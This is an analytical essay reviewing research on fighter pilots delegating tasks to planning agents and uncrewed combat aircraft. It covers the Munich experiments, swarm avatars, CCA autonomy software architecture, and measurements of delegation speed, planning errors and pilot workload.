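A planning agent can schedule a strike because it can estimate how long the strike will take. Under the Munich group's narrower definition of a swarm, no aircraft has a plan or a finishing time, so the swarm avatar has to supply both. To translate an order like "search this valley", it might change settings such as each aircraft's speed, general direction and distance from its neighbours.

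The avatar stands for the whole swarm, so each swarm has a single row on the Munich timeline. The row appears when the swarm launches and looks the same for ten aircraft or forty. A thin line before the task's block shows the flight from the launch point. A strike can wait for the swarm's search to finish, as T3 waited for T2.

The avatar also keeps the pilot from steering individual members. Twelve small aircraft might be searching a valley, each keeping 300 metres from its neighbours, when the pilot notices a truck and drags one aircraft towards it. In response, some of its neighbours close up, others spread out, and a strip of ground goes unsearched. If the pilot drags a second aircraft into the gap, its neighbours shift too. Ordering the avatar to search more closely around the truck would change the settings for the whole group without changing the rules.

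This could explain why Coppin and Legras found that direct human intervention harmed a swarm's performance. Heilemann and colleagues treat the harm as proven, but a safer conclusion is that intervention can seriously harm performance, since swarms follow different rules and some may tolerate interference better than others.

A pilot therefore influences a swarm mostly before it acts. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call this anticipatory supervision, where a person sets the limits for the system's decisions. They argue that with decentralised control, a person can set such limits or review the results afterwards, but can't usefully supervise from moment to moment. For a swarm in the valley, the pilot would mark the village as off limits before launch. The timeline shows the whole swarm as a single row, so if four of the twelve aircraft have crashed, the pilot will know only if the avatar reports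 it.

### How a plan can be correct and still wrong

The planning agent can solve its optimisation problem perfectly and still produce a bad plan, because somebody has to write the problem down first.

Sometimes the pilot leaves out a constraint. In the example with aircraft A, the pilot placed the attack on the missile site before the strike. Suppose the pilot had left the order to the software, and that B's check takes five minutes. With the attack first, the mission ends by minute 23. The software could instead keep the strike at minute 10 and send A back to the missile site afterwards. With the same four-minute flight, A would attack the site from minute 16 to minute 19, while B would do its check from minute 12 to minute 17. This plan ends four minutes earlier, so a planner that minimises mission time will choose it.

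However, if the missile site can reach the strike target, that plan sends A past a working missile launcher. The arithmetic is right, but the software has no rule that A must destroy the site before the strike. The pilot can add the rule only after noticing that it is missing, which is harder than spotting a mistake on the screen because the timeline doesn't show missing rules.

A plan can also obey every rule and still not be what the pilot meant. Suppose the crewed fighter carries a suitable weapon and is close enough to destroy the missile site before minute 10. Assigning it the attack would remove the threat and keep the strike and the check on time. No plan could do better on mission time, but the pilot may have brought uncrewed aircraft to avoid flying at missile sites.

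Something like this happened in the 2021 Munich experiment. Eight pilots delegated team tasks that produced 105 vehicle tasks, and they later moved nine of these to a different aircraft. Three pilots made all the changes, and in every case the planning agent had assigned the task to the pilot's own jet. Heilemann and colleagues call these nine assignments incorrect decisions, though they fit the objective the software was given. A higher penalty for using the crewed fighter might have prevented all nine, but the other five pilots might not have wanted it. The researchers suggest that designers allow for such differences between pilots, or that the planning agent learn them.

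Pilots disliked nine of the planner's 105 assignments enough to change them. That proportion isn't the planner's error rate, because some of the other 96 may have been poor choices that nobody questioned. Heilemann and colleagues recommend building some failures into the planning agent and the aircraft in future studies to make the system more realistic.

### The software in the American aircraft

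The Munich group has described in some detail how its prototype works, but much less is public about the software in the CCAs. In July 2024 officials disclosed that five companies were working on it but withheld their names for security reasons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The Air Force confirmed two of them, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, in February 2026.

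The U.S. Air Force has been more open about how the software fits into the aircraft. The slides in *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divide the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy comes from the aircraft's manufacturer and handles basic flying. Mission autonomy, which the Air Force buys separately, handles tactics. Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". Mission autonomy corresponds most closely to the Munich onboard agent.

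A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how the mission autonomy software connects to the flight software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes a take-off in which a person gives the order, and the mission autonomy software receives it and has the flight software carry it out. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains that software suppliers build specific behaviours with a shared development kit. The Air Force published the standard in July 2026 and announced it in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

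The main attraction is that the Air Force can change the mission software without buying a new aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* advertises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months", but Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting the company's Hivemind software to a new aircraft takes weeks. The two estimates may refer to different jobs, since switching between programs already installed is much quicker. In February 2026 Anduril's prototype switched from Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice software during a single flight.

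Separating the two kinds of software also lets suppliers update tactics without casting doubt on the aircraft's basic safety. But it doesn't prevent the planning errors described above. An aircraft with faultless flight software can still fly into range of a missile site if its mission software is missing a constraint.

Swapping software also creates a difficulty for the pilot. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, told the AFA panel that the pilot's interface stays the same when the software behind it changes. Jensen said there that the competing programs are not equal. A pilot might therefore press the same button on two days and see the aircraft carry out the order differently. Jensen would eventually like suppliers to fix a behaviour overnight and deliver a new version the next morning, so even one supplier's software could behave differently from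 day to day.

Pilots will have some say in how the automation behaves. Under the contracts of June 2026, the U.S. Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software's combat capability matches its users' needs and feedback. This rewards suppliers for listening to pilots, though pilots don't always make the fewest mistakes with the software they prefer.

The Air Force hasn't made clear how much of the mission software is learned, meaning that engineers trained it on examples or simulated trials instead of writing its rules. Dogfighting exercises offer some hints. FlightGlobal reports that Hivemind controlled the X-62, a test aircraft based on the F-16, in 2023 exercises that used agents trained by machine learning. By 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and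 combat beyond visual range was the next step. But dogfighting is mostly rapid manoeuvring, which software can practise millions of times in simulation. Deciding which of four aircraft should check a strike is a different kind of problem, and a supplier could easily use learned software for one and written rules for the other.

The companies' descriptions don't make clear whether the automation learns from experience. Collins describes its Sidekick software as adapting to the pilot's working style, according to Space War, which could mean that it learns or that it has personal settings. Jensen hopes for overnight updates, but the supplier's engineers would make those changes after hearing from the pilots, so the aircraft would not have to learn in flight.

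If a planner built from written rules lacks a constraint, an engineer can find the gap and add the rule. A trained network has no list of rules to edit, so engineers would have to retrain it or put a separate check around it, and then test whether its other behaviour had changed.

It is also unclear where the coordination will take place. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* slides promise "intent-based commands and monitoring" for aircraft that people manage in teams rather than fly. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* adds that such commands let one operator manage several aircraft. Helfrich said that pilots trying out the interface came to prefer giving orders as plays. None of this shows whether a single play can cover several CCAs or, if it can, whether software in the cockpit divides up the work or the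 aircraft divide it among themselves. If the aircraft do it, their designers will have to solve the problem that the Munich researchers avoided by moving the planning into the cockpit.

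## Does a planning agent make delegation faster and more accurate?

A planning agent does the arithmetic of a plan, but the pilot still has to pick the target, enter the order and review the result. The time saved therefore depends on how much of the work was arithmetic. In the first of two experiments published in 2021, Heilemann and colleagues measured the time saved by having the same eight people plan similar missions with and without the agent.

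### The same pilots, with and without the agent

Four of the eight participants had last served on the Eurofighter and four on the Tornado. One of the Tornado group was a weapon systems officer, who works the sensors and weapons from the back seat. The participants' flying experience ranged from 480 to 3,500 hours. Each flew four missions from take-off to landing, two with the planning agent and two planning by hand. When planning by hand, they still gave the uncrewed aircraft whole tasks rather than piloting those aircraft remotely, but they had to fit the tasks together themselves.

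Every mission included several situations that required new orders. In the researchers' example, the pilot starts with one target, receives the next over a communication link and has to replan in the air. A missile site then appears on the approach. Finally, the pilot searches an area and plans attacks on the vehicles found there, and another missile site appears when the team is already in range.

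Every pilot used both methods, so a naturally quick pilot couldn't make one look better, but practice could. The researchers don't report the order of the missions. If the pilots planned by hand first, anything they learned would have improved their results with the agent.

### What the 0.9 seconds leave out

Most delegations took about as long with the planning agent as by hand, but many more of those by hand took over 20 seconds. Heilemann and colleagues removed all of these slow delegations, from both methods, before comparing averages. Among the rest, the agent saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62 seconds).

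The test covered 417 delegations, about 13 per mission, so the saving comes to about 12 seconds per mission. This is also small compared with the ordinary variation between delegations. If the times roughly follow a bell curve, a random delegation with the agent would be faster than a random one done by hand about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent made no difference.

The researchers removed extreme values, which took out many of the cases in which the agent helps most. Most of the slow delegations by hand involved tasks that were tied to other tasks, so the planning itself probably made them slow. Researchers often have good reason to remove extreme values, because a delay may have nothing to do with the planning method, as when a pilot stops halfway through an order to answer the radio.

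A made-up example shows how a few slow delegations can increase the average time saved. Suppose 100 ordinary delegations average 9 seconds by hand, and another 100 average 8 seconds with the agent. Suppose there are also five slow delegations by hand, at 40 seconds each, and one with the agent, at 25 seconds. Without the slow ones, the agent saves an average of 1 second. With them, the averages are about 10.5 and 8.2 seconds, so the agent saves about 2.3 seconds.

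So the 0.9-second saving is an estimate for delegations that went smoothly, and the average saving across all delegations was probably larger. The paper doesn't give the average with the slow cases included, which would have shown how much the estimate depends on the cut-off.

The confidence interval is calculated as if the 417 delegations were independent, but they come from only eight pilots. If the agent helps some pilots much more than others, the interval is too narrow to predict how much the agent would help a ninth pilot.

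### Tasks that depend on each other

The researchers then looked separately at tasks with dependencies. A pilot who schedules these by hand must make each knock-on change as a separate step, and may forget one.

This time Heilemann and colleagues removed only delegations that took more than 30 seconds. They also compared ranks instead of averages, because they had few cases and the times with the agent didn't follow a bell curve. The agent's advantage was far clearer in this comparison. If the two groups were about the same size, the published statistics correspond to roughly 16 delegations in each. Pairing each delegation made by hand with each one made with the agent gives 256 pairs, and the one made by hand was faster in only about 11.

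Pilots made sixteen delegations with each method, two per pilot, so the size of the gain remains uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because sending an idle aircraft to photograph a building leaves the software almost nothing to calculate. The pilot spends the time choosing and pressing buttons, which the agent doesn't speed up. The agent is useful when a late change affects several aircraft, and changes tend to come late in combat.

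In a questionnaire, the pilots rated planning with the agent as faster and said they preferred it. They may have been influenced more by the few delegations they struggled to plan by hand than by the many in which the agent saved them a second.

### Three errors against two

Across all the missions, the pilots themselves made three errors when planning by hand and two when planning with the agent, such as putting tasks in an order that broke a rule about which had to come first. Finding and correcting an error took them about 180 seconds on average by hand and about 20 seconds with the agent.

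Five errors are too few to show that the agent prevents errors. A three-to-two split is the most even one possible, and the most likely result if the agent made no difference. Even a five-to-zero split, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in 16. To find out whether an agent cuts errors by a third, for example, researchers would need many more missions or much harder ones.

The correction times also come from only five errors, and a single error that went unnoticed for several minutes could account for most of the difference. Even if each of the three errors made by hand took longer to fix than either of the other two, that order would occur by chance one time in ten, so Heilemann and colleagues were right not to run a significance test.

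Still, the evidence that the planning agent helps pilots correct errors is stronger than the evidence that it prevents them, because there is a known reason why it would help with correction. The agent pointed out a conflict as soon as it arose, whereas a pilot planning by hand had to notice it without help. In three minutes, a jet at 800 km/h covers 40 kilometres, which may be the whole distance to a missile site that the plan overlooked. The result applies only to violations of rules the software knows, not to poor plans that break none of them.

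The paper nevertheless concludes that the agent makes planning less prone to error. The pilots agreed in their questionnaires, but they had seen very few errors to base that opinion on.

For *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the same university, ten fighter pilots flew a simulated mission with three uncrewed aircraft. They had to destroy two ballistic missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterwards, Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot and asked what they had meant to achieve with their orders. The pilots had used a function properly in 178 cases, while in 39 the function didn't suit what they wanted.

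| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pilot accepted an unsuitable default setting | 16 |
| The software chose a different aircraft from the one the pilot wanted | 9 |
| The pilot pressed the wrong button or made an accidental gesture | 7 |
| The pilot misunderstood what a function was for | 5 |
| The pilot changed the plan but activated it much too late | 2 |

Dudek counted consecutive similar uses as one, so these figures don't give an error rate, but they do show where the errors come from. All 16 cases in the first row occurred because the default altitude for reconnaissance was above the clouds, where the aircraft couldn't take usable pictures. Some pilots noticed early, while others lost time on the search. A default saves a few seconds on each order, but can waste far more time if it is wrong and nobody checks it.

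### What the pilots left to the agent

When a task needed only one aircraft, the pilots in the 2021 experiment mostly fixed the task's position in the list themselves. Some almost always did this, while others preferred to name the aircraft and leave the position open. One either fixed the position or left the whole assignment to the software. Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the pilots weren't overloaded, since a pilot short of time would probably have chosen the level with the fewest decisions. The agent's measured speed also reflects how these pilots chose to use it, and they could have been faster by leaving more decisions to the agent.

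When a situation called for several aircraft to work together, the same pilots gave up much more of the planning. They used a team task in 13 of these 16 situations (81.25%) and gave each aircraft its own task in the other three. Team tasks were 9.5 seconds faster on average, about ten times the time the agent saved on ordinary delegations.

That comparison is less fair than the one between the agent and planning by hand. The researchers decided which missions a pilot would plan by hand, but the pilots decided when to use a team task. They may have handled the awkward situations without one, and those would have taken longer with any method. Team tasks are almost certainly faster, because one order replaces several, but some of the 9.5-second difference may come from the situations the pilots picked.

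Pilots also lose some of the time saved when they correct the software's choices. Three of the eight pilots did this with the nine tasks it had given to their own jets. In a later trial by Dudek, a single delegation by touchscreen took a median of 8.9 seconds. If moving a task takes about as long, one correction cancels nearly all the time that a team task saves.

Dudek's ten pilots had the same disagreement with the software. They also objected to nine assignments. In five of these, the software had chosen the pilot's own jet, and in the other four, the pilots wanted a different uncrewed aircraft for tactical reasons. The software mainly favored short mission plans and did not account for the direction in which each aircraft was flying. A pilot who saw an uncrewed aircraft heading straight for a missile site already in range expected it to get the job, but the software sometimes chose another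 aircraft.

Two groups of pilots had the same complaint, so it is unlikely that the first three pilots were unusual. The shared complaint also suggests that the problem is hard to fix by adjusting one setting. Dudek proposes letting pilots set standing rules for the software, showing them what an aircraft intends to do, and improving the tactics.

### Should the software go first?

The 2021 experiment included no deliberate failures of the planning agent or the aircraft, a limit that Heilemann and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for speed as well as trust, because pilots can safely accept a plan from reliable software after a glance but have a reason to check it if they know the software sometimes fails. One extra second of checking per order would cancel the average saving of 0.9 seconds.

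Dudek did build software failures into a trial with eight fighter pilots. Every 20 seconds, a new group of objects appeared on the map, usually a mix of enemy and neutral ones. The pilots had to set the direction and fuse of an attack to destroy the enemy objects and spare the neutral ones. In one mission, the software filled in these settings and the pilots could change them. In the other, the pilots chose the settings first, and the software flagged their choice if it had found better settings. In each mission, the software gave wrong answers for 4 of the 24 groups.

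The pilots were faster when the software went first (a median of 6.3 seconds per order) than when it checked their work (10.6 seconds). They also attacked more of the targets that they could hit without harming neutral objects, 93.8% against 89.4%. Accuracy barely differed, with four faulty orders out of a possible 160 when the software went first and five when it checked their work. The pilots took longer with both methods when the software was wrong.

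This trial had no mission without software support, so we can't determine from it how much either kind of help improves performance. It does show that the order of the work greatly affects speed. A pilot who solves the problem and then has to consider an objection does some of the work twice. Dudek suggests letting the software go first for frequent, minor decisions and having it check the pilot's choice for rare, important ones, where a second opinion matters more than a few seconds. The pilots found the checking software's errors more obvious but were no better at avoiding faulty orders with it, so the advice to use it for important decisions is still a hypothesis.

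The display also made checking unusually easy because it showed which objects an attack was expected to hit. A pilot reviewing a plan for four aircraft gets no such preview of whether it will work.

### The way in can matter as much as the plan

The planning agent can start work only after the pilot has entered the order, and how long that takes depends on the controls. In a trial for Dudek, the same eight pilots sent three uncrewed aircraft to stop vehicles from crossing a river. They gave orders by touchscreen gesture, by voice, or by looking at an object and pressing buttons on the stick and throttle. Median times were 8.9 seconds by touch, 9.1 by voice and 10.4 by gaze. The 1.5-second gap between touch and gaze is larger than the 0.9 seconds that the planning agent saved in 2021, although the two trials used different tasks and different kinds of average.

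The ranking changed when conditions were good. Among each pilot's fastest tenth of delegations, gaze had the shortest median, at 3.8 seconds, followed by touch at 4.3 and voice at 5.8. But when symbols crowded together on the map, pilots had trouble selecting the right one by gaze or touch. After the first mission, they wrongly attacked five vehicles when using touch, five when using gaze and none when using voice. These numbers are small, but spoken orders may avoid some mistakes caused by a crowded map.

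When they could choose, the eight pilots used voice for about 76% of their orders and touch for only 2%, although touch was marginally faster. They said that reliability mattered most in choosing a method, with speed second. Dudek and Schulte (2023) had reported a similar pattern earlier, in *Comparison of Delegation Methods for Task-Based UAV Guidance*, where ten participants in a fighter simulator were fastest by touchscreen but mostly chose to speak. Voice had done badly in the 2018 helicopter simulation by Levulis and colleagues, so these later results are a real change, at least in a simulator without G-forces or a busy radio.

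In the river trial, pilots could let the software choose the aircraft, which tended to be faster but could cause problems later. The software picked an aircraft with a suitable weapon but didn't spread weapon use evenly across the team, so pilots sometimes had to name one themselves to keep all three useful.

### Results from other settings

None of Dudek's four trials with fighter pilots repeated the comparison with planning by hand, so they extend the 2021 experiment but do not confirm its times. Research outside the fighter cockpit points in a similar direction. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) tested a planning agent with military pilots in a helicopter simulator at the same university. Other users asked to borrow the uncrewed aircraft, and the agent worked out how to fit their requests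 into the mission plan. More automation improved the pilots' performance but reduced their situation awareness, a loss that measuring only speed and errors would have missed.

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a different research group studied operators who supervised several drones in search and rescue with advice from a software agent. The operators followed most of the advice and strongly preferred to have it. On average, they thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. That difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.039), which looks only for an improvement, but it would have missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. These are also the operators' own estimates, and people can easily overestimate how many drones they can manage.

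### When even a fast order is too slow

All these savings depend on the pilot having time to give an order, and Heilemann and colleagues admit that the pilot may not have it in the most urgent situations.

One remedy is for the software to start the work. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System in Manned Unmanned Teaming Missions*, Heilemann and Schulte (2020) tested software that responded to threats by giving a hint, simplifying the pilot's choice or taking over completely. When a threat endangered the crewed fighter and the uncrewed aircraft, the German Air Force pilots rated the two stronger forms of help very positively, and countermeasures came much sooner after the threat appeared. The pilots disliked strong intervention when the threat was low.

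Another option is to shorten the order and leave the pilot in charge. Six fighter pilots who tried the complete system for Dudek thought it very important to be able to send some orders immediately, without reviewing the plan first. They most wanted this for moving uncrewed aircraft and for attacking missile sites that appeared without warning. Four also asked for an "abort" command to pull an aircraft out of danger. The simulator already offered instant orders through touchscreen gestures, and the pilots found these suitable.

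The review step takes time, but it also lets pilots catch slips. Dudek's ten pilots made seven operating errors, including gestures that accidentally sent out a task. Removing the review would, however, prevent another kind of error, which happened twice, in which a pilot changes a plan and then forgets to activate it. A designer could allow instant orders only for actions that the pilot can easily reverse, such as moving an aircraft, and keep the review for weapons. Pilots would then still have to use the slower procedure to attack missile sites that appear suddenly, one of the uses for which they most wanted the faster one.

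## Does delegation lower the pilot's workload?

A pilot who can give an order in 9 seconds instead of 20 saves 11 seconds. If the pilot uses that time to check how the aircraft is carrying out the order, the work has changed but may not be easier.

Whether delegation lowers workload also depends on what it is compared with. Delegating tasks to three aircraft is almost certainly less work than steering all three by remote control. It can still be more work than flying a fighter with no uncrewed aircraft, which is what most fighter pilots do today.

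### How researchers measure workload

*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes mental workload from task load, which is the amount of work a person has to do. Two pilots with the same aircraft and the same target have the same task load, but one may be close to the limit of what they can handle while the other is comfortable. Researchers have to infer a pilot's effort, even when they can count the orders the pilot gives.

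The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the pilots. On the NASA-TLX, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on 100-point scales. In the full version, they also compare these six factors in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each factor's weight is the number of times the pilot chose it.

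Suppose a pilot rates mental demand at 70, time pressure at 60, effort at 50, performance at 30, frustration at 20 and physical demand at 10, and chooses them five, four, three, two, one and zero times, in that order. The weighted score is 54.7, while a plain average of the six ratings is 40. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the weighted score or both used the plain average.

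Researchers can also give the pilot a second task, such as answering simple questions. Slow or wrong answers suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. Similarly, if pilots have to fly precisely while supervising drones, their flying should get worse when the drones take up too much attention.

Cameras can record where pilots look, how long they take to find something, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Under mental strain, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) combined heart, breathing, eye, voice and muscle sensors into one workload estimate from 0 to 100. Such sensors work continuously without interrupting the pilot, but fear or a hard turn also speeds up the heart.

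### Why the measures can disagree

*Dual Frequency Head Maps* explains that people work harder to maintain their performance when a task gets harder, so their results can look steady while their workload rises. A researcher who measured only how many targets a pilot hit would miss the extra effort until the pilot could no longer keep up.

Ratings have other weaknesses. A pilot who fills in a questionnaire after landing has to sum up an hour that may have been mostly quiet but included one very difficult minute. Pilots may also be reluctant to admit that a task was too much for them. Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* that experts may play down their workload even when their performance and bodily signals suggest it was high.

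Feltman and colleagues had eight US Army helicopter aviators fly a Black Hawk simulator, with the difficulty adjusted to each person's limits. They asked the aviators for a rating from 1 to 5 every minute, which captures more detail than a questionnaire afterwards but interrupts them more. Ratings and brain signals both differed between the easy and hard flights. However, only one of the three brain measures that changed significantly moved in the direction the researchers had predicted, so it is not certain what the sensors detected.

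Bodily signals can also lag behind events. In earlier laboratory work that Feltman and colleagues describe, one kind of brain activity took about 10 seconds to settle after a task became harder and about 45 seconds after it became easier. By then, a pilot might have dealt with a missile site and moved on.

*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, argues for using several kinds of measure together, though it finds no single reliable framework for combining them. Disagreement between measures can be useful. A pilot whose workload ratings climb while performance holds steady is probably compensating, and one whose performance falls with no change in ratings may not have noticed the problem.

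### How many aircraft can one person manage?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula, called fan-out, for the number of vehicles one person can run. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. It uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work before its performance drops too far, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to put it right:

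Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an aircraft can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it works, the pilot can attend to six other aircraft for 15 seconds each and return to the first just in time, which gives a fan-out of seven.

This assumes that every aircraft needs help only when the pilot is free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that aircraft spend waiting. An aircraft may wait because the pilot is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the wait averages 15 seconds per interaction, the 15 in the formula becomes 30 and the fan-out drops to four.

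Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a desktop simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. When they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The prediction fell by 36% even for highly automated drones, which should have needed little attention. More automation lets a drone operate for longer without attention, but it also gives operators more opportunity to lose track of what the drone is doing.

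Even the lower figure is an upper limit, and it assumes the pilot never rests. In the example with seven aircraft, the pilot is busy for all 105 seconds of each cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance suffered badly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the pilot could work for about 73 seconds per cycle, enough for only four aircraft even if none had to wait.

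The formula also assumes that the person has nothing else to do. If flying and fighting take half of a fighter pilot's time, the same cycle leaves 52 seconds for the uncrewed aircraft, enough for three of them. Averages also don't show the worst moments. If a missile warning takes the pilot's full attention for 30 seconds, all the uncrewed aircraft have to wait, and they may need new orders during that time.

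Team tasks shorten the interaction time per aircraft. But the formula assumes the aircraft are independent, and a delay to one aircraft in a team may force the pilot to check the others.

The number of aircraft a pilot can run also depends on how long the pilot believes each one can manage alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people can run. They distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If an aircraft could manage alone for 90 seconds but the pilot checks it every 45, the simple formula gives four aircraft instead of seven.

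Researchers still use fan-out to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Pilots needed about 38 seconds to take manual control of a drone, including 5 seconds to understand the situation.

Pilots can supervise many more drones when the drones need very little help. Adams and colleagues had six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervise simulated drones at a desk for an hour at a time. The pilots' workload didn't differ significantly between having 25 to 30 drones in the air and having 80 to 100. The researchers say this debunks the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance, but six people are too few to rule out a difference. The pilots also always supervised the larger fleet in the second session, when they had more practice.

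The result still makes sense, since these drones handle most events themselves and don't come under fire. Military vehicles have been more demanding to supervise. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots but repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Neither the delivery pilots nor the robots' supervisor had to fly an aircraft at the same time.

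### Full missions in a fighter simulator

The Munich institute tested complete missions, from take-off to landing, in an experiment published in 2020. Eight German Air Force pilots trained for two days and then flew six missions each. They flew at three levels of difficulty, using two different sets of uncrewed aircraft at each level. Swarms had about ten members. The pilots filled in the NASA-TLX after every mission.

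| Mission | Uncrewed aircraft | Average workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a few mobile targets, with all enemy defences known | Several combat aircraft | 34.3 |
| The same | One combat aircraft and a swarm | 29.5 |
| Find an urgent target, with some defences unknown | Several combat aircraft | 36.5 |
| The same | Several combat aircraft and a swarm | 36.5 |
| Suppress a belt of air defences | Several combat aircraft that could choose targets within set areas | 41.8 |
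| The same | Several combat aircraft and a swarm of decoys | 49.0 |

No pilot reported feeling overwhelmed, even in the hardest missions. In the search for an urgent target, adding the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft without increasing workload. This supports the idea of a swarm avatar, since the pilot had only one extra team member to direct. The swarm also scanned the area in 45 seconds, compared with 225 seconds for a single combat aircraft.

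The decoy swarm had the opposite result, but the combat aircraft without decoys also had more freedom to pick their own targets. The 7-point difference could come from that freedom, from the extra work of using decoys, or from both.

This freedom came with less awareness of the missile systems. After those missions, 75% of the pilots could no longer say how many had appeared or what types they were. Pilots may not need to remember every missile site that an aircraft has dealt with successfully, but a pilot who had lost count would find it hard to notice if the aircraft missed one.

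The researchers report that the pilots trusted the aircraft and kept monitoring to a minimum. Yet by their analysis, the pilots spent 32% of mission time monitoring, 46% flying and navigating, 27% planning and 53% on the tactical situation. The shares total more than 100% because pilots did several things at once. Perhaps they glanced at the uncrewed aircraft often but rarely examined what those aircraft were doing.

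Pilots still made mistakes in missions with low workload ratings. In the easiest mission, with several combat aircraft, pilots twice came closer to enemy interceptors than the rules allowed. In one of the hardest, a pilot strayed from the aircraft the team was supposed to protect.

The simulator's simplified flying may also have kept the ratings low. More importantly, the pilots never flew a mission without uncrewed aircraft and never steered those aircraft by hand. The experiment therefore shows that delegation can keep workload manageable, but not how much it lowers workload.

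### Supervising drones in close formation

*Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance* (McMullen and Grass, 2013), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, used a flying task that needed much more attention. Thirty-four US military fighter aviators followed another jet closely in an F/A-18 simulator. Each flew for five minutes with no other task, five minutes while finding a ground target with a camera pod, and five minutes while supervising drones on a tablet.

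The drone task resembled the missions in earlier sections. The pilot sent two reconnaissance drones to four sites, studied their pictures to find a missile launcher, and then sent attack drones against it. The enemy always shot down the first two. The task took at least 36 actions on the tablet, which hung at the left edge of the canopy.

The researchers measured how far each pilot fell behind the lead jet. They excluded one pilot, who had trailed by about 700 feet during the side tasks, for not following the instruction to stay close. For the other 33, the average distance was 166 feet with no side task, 238 with the camera pod and 281 with the drones.

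Both side tasks clearly disrupted the flying, but the higher average distance with the drones comes largely from three pilots who fell back more than 650 feet. Without those three, the gap between the drone and pod averages shrinks from 43 feet to about 14. The median distance, based on the individual results listed in the thesis, was 226 feet with the pod and 227 with the drones.

Supervising drones disrupted a typical pilot's flying about as much as a familiar targeting task did. A few pilots, however, almost stopped holding formation, and for safety they matter more than the average. They may only have needed practice, since all the pilots had trained extensively with camera pods but had just learned the drone task. Pilots with more flying hours did not do significantly better.

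Workload measures can disagree. The pilots rated the two side tasks almost alike, with about 55% placing each between an ideal workload and one that was too high, and these ratings don't show that three pilots had dropped so far back. Heart data might have helped explain why, but the recordings were too incomplete and erratic to use.

McMullen and Grass admit that combining close formation flying with these tasks wasn't realistic. They chose this severe test because small lapses of attention would show up in the distance measurements. A pilot with a good autopilot and more room would have fewer problems. The tablet also required a separate order for almost every step, so a design that let pilots delegate the whole search and strike might have disrupted their flying less.

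### Losing track of where the drones are

Pilots can also lose track of the drones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots to find a named drone on a map and measured how quickly their eyes reached it. The pilots assigned tasks to up to seven drones in a simulator but didn't have to fly.

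The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the times didn't rise steadily with the number of drones. The researchers added drones as the session went on, so practice may have partly hidden any slowdown.

These results are not strong enough to support Shillig and colleagues' conclusion that pilots can track far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected. The pilots' mistakes are more informative. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, especially one they had recently dealt with. In a fight, a pilot could easily have a clear picture of a drone they have just given an order but only a vague one of a drone that has been searching quietly for five minutes.

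### Does a shorter order make the job easier?

None of these experiments compared steering with delegation while keeping the rest of the mission the same. Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology made that comparison with a computer model. The model scores each of the pilot's activities on the vision, hearing, thought, speech and movement it requires, then adds the scores of everything the pilot is doing at once. A total above 60 counts as overload.

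*Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) based its workload model on recordings of nine former military pilots who each commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft in a simulator. The drones raised the pilot's average workload from 33.8 to 42.3, and the modeled workload exceeded 60 when radio calls arrived during busy moments. A radio call adds 6.6 points, so a pilot already at 55 cannot take one without exceeding 60.

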